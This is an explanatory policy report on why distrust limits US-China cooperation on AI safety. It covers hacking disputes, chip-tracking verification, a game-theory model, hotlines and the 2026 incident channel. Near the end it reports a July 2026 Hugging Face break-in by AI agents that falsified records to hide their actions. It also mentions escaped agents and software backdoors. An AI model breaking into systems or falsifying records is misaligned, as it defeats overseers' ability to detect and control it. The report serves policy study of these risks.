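| Newspapers, later China | The NSA broke into Huawei (reported 2014) | Leaked NSA documents | The United States said it does not pass secrets to its companies | None, because it came before the pledge and the reported aim was intelligence |
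| China | The NSA hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University (reported 2022) | Descriptions of tools and working hours | The United States has not confirmed it | None |
| China | The NSA attacked the Asian Winter Games and nearby infrastructure in 2025 | Three names and a count of attacks | The United States has not confirmed it | The UN norm, if the attacks impaired public services |
| China | The NSA pre-positioned at the National Time Service Center from 2022 | A ministry statement and a description of tools | China says Washington has never responded | The UN norm only if damage follows |
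| Chinese security specialists | NightEagle stole from Chinese AI and chip companies from 2023 | One company's technical account and an unnamed expert | No public American reply known | The main 2015 pledge, if a government was involved and meant to help its companies |

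## How distrust blocks or narrows cooperation on AI safety

Distrust makes some kinds of cooperation on AI look dangerous and others easy to cancel. But the United States and China can still cooperate despite the accusations about hacking and containment. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, while American officials were still investigating the Salt Typhoon hacks.

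### Safety knowledge that may help the rival

Research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models better behaved and more useful. A government that shares such a technique may end up improving its rival's products or weapons.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of joint safety work. It could advance AI's dangerous abilities in general, help the rival catch up, or expose secrets about other important technology. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software the two sides write together.

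The disputes over hacking make exposing secrets especially worrying. To estimate how much damage AI could do to an electricity grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak. American officials who believe Chinese hackers have already been inside the grid will not share that information. China's Ministry of State Security, which says the NSA attacked the country's time service, has the same reason to refuse.

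Even testing methods can be sensitive, because sharing them may help a rival improve its own models. Testers who want to know whether a model could help build a weapon try to get the best performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that some developers later built the instruction into their products.

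In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. When China asked for similar help in the 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design.

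An AI method would be easiest to share if it made any model safer without showing how to build a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest techniques that reliably stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as these techniques reveal no commercial or military secrets.

Distrust affects universities less. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Distrust is a bigger obstacle to sharing unpublished knowledge, such as how unreleased frontier models fail in tests.

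### Inspection that looks like spying

An agreement to limit AI would need checks, and equipment that can check on a rival can often spy on it too. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, has already run into this problem.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. The US government had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip to China. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features, according to the news site Vietnam Star.

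Members of both parties in Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May to stop smuggling. As quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on advanced chips before their export to any foreign country. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally would therefore have carried the feature too.

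The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By July, lawmakers were trying to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the curbs, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

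On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the three measures in the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would now require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor the inventory. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

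In December 2025, without waiting for legislation, Nvidia introduced software that lets customers track their own chips, and said it contained no "kill switch" for turning them off remotely (Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025)). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking system. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 processors and lets customers prove their identity and location to American auditors.

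A location check can show roughly where a chip is without revealing what it is computing. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. But the chip's owner may find it hard to confirm that the hardware does nothing else. Chinese regulators also know from the Snowden documents that the NSA tried to spy on foreigners through Huawei's equipment, so they have some reason to fear that the agency would use Nvidia's chips in the same way.

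It is unclear how sincerely Chinese officials fear backdoors in Nvidia's chips. The CAC published no evidence of one, and Beijing had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Huawei's chips. Beijing later reportedly allowed large purchases of Nvidia's H200s, which it is unlikely to have done if it were convinced that the chips were spying devices.

American proposals to track chips would make it harder to present the technology as neutral. Under the Chip Security Act, only the US government would receive the location data, and it would use the data to keep chips out of China. A joint limit on AI training might use similar technology but give the results to both governments. Chinese officials would probably still be suspicious of location checks in a treaty if they had first encountered them as a way to enforce an embargo.

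Physical inspections would be more intrusive. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware, weaknesses and security systems. A government that helped design the checking equipment could also build in a flaw that let it cheat. They suggest developing the equipment openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, or using devices that work without detailed knowledge of the chips.

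### Warnings that the other side may not believe

A government that receives a warning about an AI accident has to decide whether it really was an accident. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a Track II dialogue, Kyle Chan describes attackers who make their attack appear to come from another country. Chan recommends a hotline so that Washington and Beijing can identify the source of such an attack before the crisis escalates.

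Such a conversation can fail, as it did in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course. Washington called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but Beijing declined the call. In June the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country, though it still considered the balloon a surveillance device. Beijing's claim that the balloon had drifted off course may have been true, but it did little to calm the dispute.

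An AI accident could be harder to explain, because investigators might have no evidence comparable to the balloon's wreckage to help them tell a malfunction from an attack. American officials who heard Chinese diplomats blame criminals for Volt Typhoon may suspect that a Chinese claim of a "runaway agent" is another excuse. Chinese officials who think Washington invented the Chinese state's role in Volt Typhoon may be just as suspicious of an American warning.

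This suspicion also discourages honest warnings. A government that reports an accident reveals a weakness and may still be accused of an attack. The incident channel of September 2026 will therefore work better if warnings include something useful, such as a way to detect and stop the escaped program. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would be reluctant to provide that, so the recipient could find the warning somewhat credible without trusting the sender. Chan also wants the two sides to use the channel regularly in calm periods to exchange information about new risks.

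### Risk as a form of leverage

Chinese leaders may sometimes prefer to leave a risk in place. Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in October 2023 that Beijing was rejecting efforts to manage the risk of nuclear escalation because it feared such efforts would make it safer for the United States to provoke a military conflict.

If American warships sail close to islands that China claims, a collision could lead to war, which gives American leaders a reason to keep their distance. A reliable hotline and clear rules for such encounters would reduce that danger, but they might also encourage the Americans to sail closer. A Chinese leader who thinks this way will see the danger as an easy way to deter them. Zhao thought China's political leaders were more interested than its experts in using risk this way, and that the experts were more willing to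 accept crisis management.

Zhao's argument was about nuclear weapons and fits only some AI dangers. It could apply to military AI. If American commanders hesitate to use autonomous drones near Taiwan because nobody can predict what the drones will do, a joint standard that made them more predictable might remove a restraint that Beijing values.

Zhao's argument applies much less well to loss of control over AI. An escaped AI system could do as much damage in China as in the United States, and Beijing could not raise the danger when American ships approached and lower it when they left. China also agreed to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and to the incident channel, which suggests that this fear does not lead it to reject every measure to reduce risk. The argument may still explain why Beijing would accept a line for reporting accidents but resist detailed rules for military encounters.

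### Talks that stop over other quarrels

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other fields, including climate change and drug control. Climate talks resumed after about three months, but Biden and Xi did not agree to restore the military talks until November 2023.

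In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control and proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The first round had taken place only the previous November.

Cancelling talks is an attractive punishment because it does little immediate harm to the side that cancels and hurts whichever side wants them more. Beijing had also suspended the joint Cyber Working Group in 2014. Washington uses the tactic too, as when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing during the balloon dispute.

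The AI talks stalled even though China did not suspend them over Taiwan. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive result. Zheng Lefeng, writing in the Brookings collection, blames both the change of government in the United States and differences over threats and policy. A crisis over Taiwan could also easily end such talks.

Leaders can still reach some agreements while talks are suspended. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons four months after the arms control talks stopped. But officials need regular meetings to work out how to apply a sentence agreed at a summit. The military talks stopped for fifteen months, longer than Amodei thought AI agents might need to become able to take over the internet.

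### When restraint pays: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show how trust and verification interact. Two governments each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

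Both governments do best if both restrain, but each does worst if it restrains alone, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each government, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is worth more only if *p* is above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to restrain would still do better on average by racing.

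Past breaches lower the estimate of *p*. Suppose an American official is 75 per cent confident that China would keep an AI agreement, then considers the evidence that it broke its 2015 pledge on hacking. The official estimates a 90 per cent chance of seeing such evidence if China would cheat on AI, and a 30 per cent chance if it would keep the agreement, since even then it might have disobedient agencies or face false accusations. By Bayes' rule, the official's confidence falls to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.225), or 50 per cent, which is too low to justify restraint.

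If the official thinks there was a 60 per cent chance that even a government willing to keep an AI agreement would have left that record, the official's confidence falls only to 2/3, which is just enough for restraint. So the strength of the evidence about 2015 matters. A Chinese official could make the same calculation about the American export restrictions that followed trade talks in 2025.

**Verification** lowers the threshold. Suppose each side catches cheating in time with probability *d*, after which both race and receive 2. Restraining against a cheat is now worth 2*d* on average, and cheating against a restrained rival is worth 3 − *d*. Restraint pays if

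4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*) ≥ (3 − *d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* ≥ (2 − 2*d*)/(3 − *d*). If *d* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4. The official whose confidence had fallen to 50 per cent should now choose restraint, without trusting China any more than before.

Verification can also expose secrets, and that harm can cancel its benefit. If inspections reduce the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 3 in this way, the threshold at *d* = 0.5 rises back to 2/3, the same as without inspections.

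If a government values winning alone above mutual restraint, racing alone might be worth 5 to it instead of 3. Without verification, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do, because 5 is better than 4 if the rival holds back and 2 is better than 0 if the rival races. More trust cannot change that, but verification can, because it reduces the chance of winning by cheating. The threshold becomes (2 − 2*d*)/(1 + *d*).

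| Chance of catching cheating in time | Minimum *p* if winning alone is worth 3 | Minimum *p* if winning alone is worth 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.67 | Restraint never pays |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | Restraint never pays |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

One government's wish to win can also lead the other to race. If Chinese officials believe Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", they will think American restraint less likely and may race even if they would prefer mutual restraint.

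The example assumes that both governments think an AI race is dangerous. An official who doubts that AI could escape control may consider a race almost as good as mutual restraint, and would see little reason to hold back even with good verification.

### Whether AI can be checked as missiles were

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while each was preparing for war with the other. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why the United States and China have no agreed limits on AI.

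Arms control relied heavily on checking compliance. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. American and Soviet scientists had also developed methods of checking together, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control agreements to progress.

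Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2026, argue that distrustful governments could check limits on AI too. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their plan relies on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a concentrated supply chain. It would work roughly as follows:

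- Governments find existing chips through sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Inspectors have continuing physical access to the monitored chips and check whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant features on the chips could later replace some of these inspections.
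- Developers need approval to train a model with more than 10²² calculations, and may not use more than 10²⁴.

The limit of 16 chips is low enough to make secret training slow. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But they could reach 10²² in about a week, so a small hidden site could still train a model that was supposed to need approval.

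Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, is more doubtful, expecting AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. O'Hanlon is partly discussing a different problem from Scher and colleagues. A data centre with thousands of chips uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, whereas a criminal using an existing model to plan an attack needs far less equipment.

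Other differences between AI and missiles also make AI harder to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles, and any missile over the limit is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. But the same AI chip can run a permitted chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next, so inspectors have to check what it is doing. That brings them much closer to commercial and military secrets. A thief can also copy a finished model, while each new missile has to be built in a factory.

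Better methods will also let developers do more with the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used only about four times their upper limit. They would therefore also restrict some research. This may be the hardest part of the plan to check, because a few people can work on a new training method without using many chips or much electricity.

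Smuggling suggests that even chips are hard to track. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable. At the price Scher and colleagues give, a billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100s, or 2,000 times the number they would allow at an unmonitored site. But the United States was enforcing its export rules without China's help. Under a joint agreement, Chinese police would also look for hidden chips, unless the Chinese government was hiding them itself.

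Governments could therefore probably detect a very large secret training project, as long as such projects need thousands of chips. They would be much less likely to detect forbidden research or small training runs. In the numerical example, *d* may therefore be fairly high for a limit on the largest models and low for a ban on dangerous research.

Better technology would not remove the political obstacles. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. A separate dispute can also disrupt an existing inspection system. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

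### Subjects that rivals can still discuss

Two papers from 2025 looked for AI subjects that rivals could discuss despite these problems. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both, but the papers used different criteria.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which American and Chinese documents already agreed. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding of a subject, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities. Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas against their four risks to find where cooperation would be least dangerous.

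| Subject | Agreement in the documents (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Danger of cooperating (Bucknall and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of AI systems | Strong | Lower, if the work consists of shared standards |
| Testing models | Moderate | Higher, especially for dangerous abilities |
| Protecting models from theft | Moderate, as part of cybersecurity | Lower for general standards, higher for details of actual defences |
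| Research on verification | Not assessed | Lower, though inspections could expose secrets |
| Shared computing facilities | Not assessed | Higher |
| Controls on chips and data | Weak | Not assessed |

The papers differ most on tests for dangerous abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss these tests, because both governments value testing and want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. Bucknall and colleagues consider testing one of the harder areas for cooperation. The governments could address both views by agreeing on which abilities are unacceptable while keeping their most sensitive test methods secret.

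Even limited cooperation on testing would take some work, because an American and a Chinese official could both support "chemical safety tests" and have different tests in mind. Siddiqui and colleagues found that one Chinese government-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In American documents, the concern was whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon.

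The weak agreement on chips and data is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to limit AI development, because plans like that of Scher and colleagues depend on controlling chips. Siddiqui and colleagues leave limits on computing power to unofficial Track II dialogues and recommend that official standards talks cover ordinary product safety, such as whether a system works reliably and resists attempts to trick it.

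Their American evidence is now dated. Government agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages they analysed, and the analysis relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Chinese officials have written more about loss of control since 2024, so the two countries may now agree on that subject more than the paper found. The researchers also used their own judgement to classify the passages and did not formally measure how consistently they did so.

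Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, proposes that cooperation deal with specific dangers rather than political differences, proceed in small steps, and leave room for economic development. The advice to take small steps resembles *Qiushi*'s proposal to begin with less sensitive subjects, but Qi would start closer to the real dangers, for example with safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The condition about development would make it hard to include a general slowdown.

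Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that the two governments agree on what counts as an "AI incident", how serious it must be before a government has to report it, and what information to share with whom. Neither government would have to open its data centres or reveal how its models work.

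## What the two governments have agreed on AI despite the distrust

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but did not publish a definition of a serious incident. The agreement followed several smaller steps that began in 2023. None of these steps limits what either country may build.

### From Bletchley to Lima

On 1 November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They acknowledged the dangers of AI and promised to study the risks together, but the declaration doesn't commit anyone to specific actions.

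Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. The officials met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later joined Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's North American department, led the Chinese. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

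Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government put this in its own written account of the meeting. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. But the statement covers only the final decision, so an AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles to a human commander would not breach it.

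### The talks of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent announced on 14 May that the two countries would start talks on AI, but these talks do not seem to have been among the summit's formal results. Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal* lists aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new economic boards, but nothing on AI.

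Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng settled the details in September. After their meeting on the 20th, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent hoped the two sides would later discuss protocols for runaway AI agents and non-state attackers. China's Commerce Ministry said the two teams had held the dialogue's first session during that week's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

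Several news reports were wrong about which AI talks between the two countries came first. United Daily News called the September session the first, and Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* expected "inaugural talks" in November, but the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, correctly called the September session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

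Trade officials run the new dialogue, whereas diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. He Lifeng and Bessent speak often, so a channel between them is less likely to fall out of use, but they also have to spend time on tariffs, which leaves less for AI. They held a video call with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, on 6 November, less than four weeks before the deadline for the next AI session. Xinhua reported that they discussed trade and that China protested about recent American restrictions, but its report did not mention AI. Such reports are short and incomplete, so the three men may still have discussed it.

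### How the September accounts differ

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September. Earlier that day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, which is still right if "formal" means a signed document. China's Foreign Ministry published its own list of eight results the next day.

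The two governments' lists nearly match on AI. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, another session in November and a channel for incidents. However, the White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese list kept "artificial intelligence". When reporters asked about this, China's Foreign Ministry politely avoided adopting the American term. It said it took the term seriously and respected it, and that everyone could keep discussing the matter as the technology developed, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*.

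The difference in terms is harmless as long as both mean the same thing. But if American officials came to use "SI" only for the most powerful systems, the two sides could disagree about whether the channel covers something like a faked recording that starts a panic.

Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry also described the purpose of the talks differently, though the published text is modest enough to suit both. On 28 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue a step towards global AI governance, in which Beijing wants the United Nations to play the central role. A day later Trump said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*).

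Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted more detail. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account of China's state broadcaster, cites someone on the Chinese negotiating side and suggests three subjects for November:

- a shared scale of AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control;
- rules for the incident channel on what a government must report, how soon and with what information, and on what happens if it does not;
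- a wider setting for the talks, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

The first two of these include loss of control, which State Security Minister Chen Yixin had left out of his list of six risks a few weeks earlier. The request for consequences is also surprising, because China did not agree to any penalty in 2015. But a social media post does not commit Beijing to anything, and the account may have been testing reactions.

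Describing the American agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in control, The Straits Times reported. The American and Chinese agendas overlap mainly on incidents.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent makes the most ambitious claim about the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026, that Trump and Xi agreed humans should be involved in military decisions. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives two versions of the rule: that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

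The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second might allow the drone to choose once a general had approved the campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike.

According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something the leaders agreed, and does not mention the military. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general.

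Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The White House had not released an account of the meeting when HeadTopics reported on it, and VOA found no written statement that mentioned the military understanding.

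Bessent may still be right. Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Argumenty i Fakty's *Раскрыты имена чиновников, сопровождавших Трампа на встрече с Си Цзиньпином* lists Bessent among the officials in the room. Most likely, the leaders talked about human control in general terms and Bessent heard, or chose to report, something firmer. If so, Beijing has not accepted a rule that others could later accuse it of breaking.

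The two governments may soon have a chance to write the rule down. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Had 'Robust Discussion' on Nuclear Non-Proliferation at APEC Summit* (2026) links to its report of a declaration that Russia, China and the United States will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that specialists still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials would need them to determine which decisions a human must make.

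### Whether the November round met and the channel works

United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for the 27th, evidently of November, and that their teams had been discussing the agenda and attendees. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) was still looking ahead to the talks in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin.

As of 5 December, there was no public report that the round had taken place or of who had attended. The officials may still have met, despite a week without news. The new Board of Trade first met on 13 November, but China's Commerce Ministry did not announce the meeting until the 19th, according to The Straits Times. The governments could also count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had understood the September text.

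The incident channel also appears to be only an agreement so far, with no public sign that it works. On 10 November Bessent spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It was also still unclear which incidents would justify using it, a question Berkowitz (2026) had raised in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

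### The agreements compared

| Step | Is it written? | What it obliges | How anyone could check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agreement, September 2015 | Yes, in two nearly identical lists | Not to steal business secrets by hacking to help companies, and to answer requests for help | No agreed method for theft, though ministers were to review the answers to requests | Nothing agreed, but the United States kept the option of sanctions |
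| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes, in one joint text | Nothing specific | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Only in separate accounts | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Yes, in both governments' accounts | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Only with access to secret command systems | Nothing agreed |
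| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Apparently not, since Bessent announced it orally | To begin talks | Talks followed in September | Nothing |
| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | Yes, in two nearly identical lists | To meet again by the end of November | Either government can announce the meeting | Nothing agreed |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, in the same lists | To set up a line, with no published duty to report any particular incident | Test calls, and comparing known incidents with the warnings sent | Nothing agreed |
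| Military understanding, November 2026 | No | By Bessent's account, to involve a human in major military operations | Only with access to secret command systems | Nothing agreed |

### Whether the channel repeats the weaknesses of 2015

The incident channel has some of the same gaps as the 2015 cyber agreement. The governments have not published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or a penalty for failing to report.

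Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different answers on the first point. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models, would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

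The agents at Hugging Face also tried to hide their actions by falsifying records. A company may therefore learn of an escape late, and its government even later. Triolo points out that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to it. Without such a rule, the two governments could keep their promise to each other and still have no information to share.

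Compliance with the channel should be easier to check than compliance with the pledge on hacking, for two reasons. First, an accuser does not have to prove intent. If a Chinese agent turned up in an American hospital's network and Beijing had known for three days without reporting it, that silence would be the breach, whatever the agent was for. Americans would still have to show when Beijing knew, which could be hard.

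A government can also report a company's accident without admitting any wrongdoing of its own. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. If both governments held companies responsible like this, they would risk less by warning each other. This would not help with accidents in military or intelligence laboratories, which governments would be least willing to report even though their rivals would most want to know about them.

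### What became of earlier hotlines

Washington and Beijing have set up several hotlines since the 1990s, but their record is poor. They agreed on a presidential line in 1997 and opened it in 1998. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. The two defence ministries got their own line in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotlines, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call about the Chinese balloon.

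The 2015 cyber agreement also included a hotline. In October 2017, American and Chinese ministers promised to make full use of it, but their dialogue on cybercrime then lapsed, and there is no public evidence that the hotline ever settled a dispute.

A common explanation for these cases is that Chinese officials cannot discuss a crisis with foreigners until the leadership has decided what to say, which can take days. Some Chinese leaders may also see silence as a way to show displeasure. Equipment was not the problem in any of the cases. The American and Soviet governments did better with the hotline they opened in 1963. Its operators exchanged test messages every hour, and the leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

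An escaped AI agent could spread while Chinese leaders were still deciding what to say. The channel would therefore be most useful if technical staff could pass on facts, such as which addresses an agent is using, before their leaders have agreed on a position. Triolo wants dedicated technical staff for the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that incidents affecting nuclear command systems should go to the leaders quickly, so the channel also needs a fast route to them.

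Routine contact between the two militaries offers a slightly better precedent. Officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 to review how well their ships and aircraft had followed agreed rules for encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). They also set the agenda for 2027. A similar annual review of AI warnings would help each side get to know its counterparts. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks, too, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

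### How much distrust explains

Distrust cannot fully explain why the two governments have agreed on so little, because both leaders have reasons to reject limits on AI that are unrelated to cheating. When Trump ruled out governing AI with Xi on 29 September, he objected that American companies would find it harder to make better products, not that Xi would break his word. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good".

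The Trump administration dislikes AI rules for reasons besides China. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it refused to sign a mild declaration that France, Germany and other US allies supported, along with dozens of other countries. Britain also refused, and China signed. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

A government that mainly wants to win would refuse a fair limit on AI even if it trusted the rival proposing it. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition. She thought this made it very hard for them to take strong action together.

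Beijing has its own reasons to be wary of limits on AI, whether or not it trusts American promises. A limit set now could leave China behind. At the White House in September, Xi welcomed the idea of managing AI but put developing it first.

Distrust explains the form of the agreements better than it explains the lack of limits on AI development. If the two governments trusted each other but both still wanted to race, they would have little reason to avoid inspections or keep test results secret, at least where only safety was involved, and they would probably have put the military understanding in writing. American reluctance to rely on Chinese promises is also real, as David Sacks's remark about trust and verification showed. But even without distrust, a limit on AI development would probably fail while Trump and Xi held their present views. More trust would be more likely to lead to a better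 incident channel, with earlier and fuller warnings.

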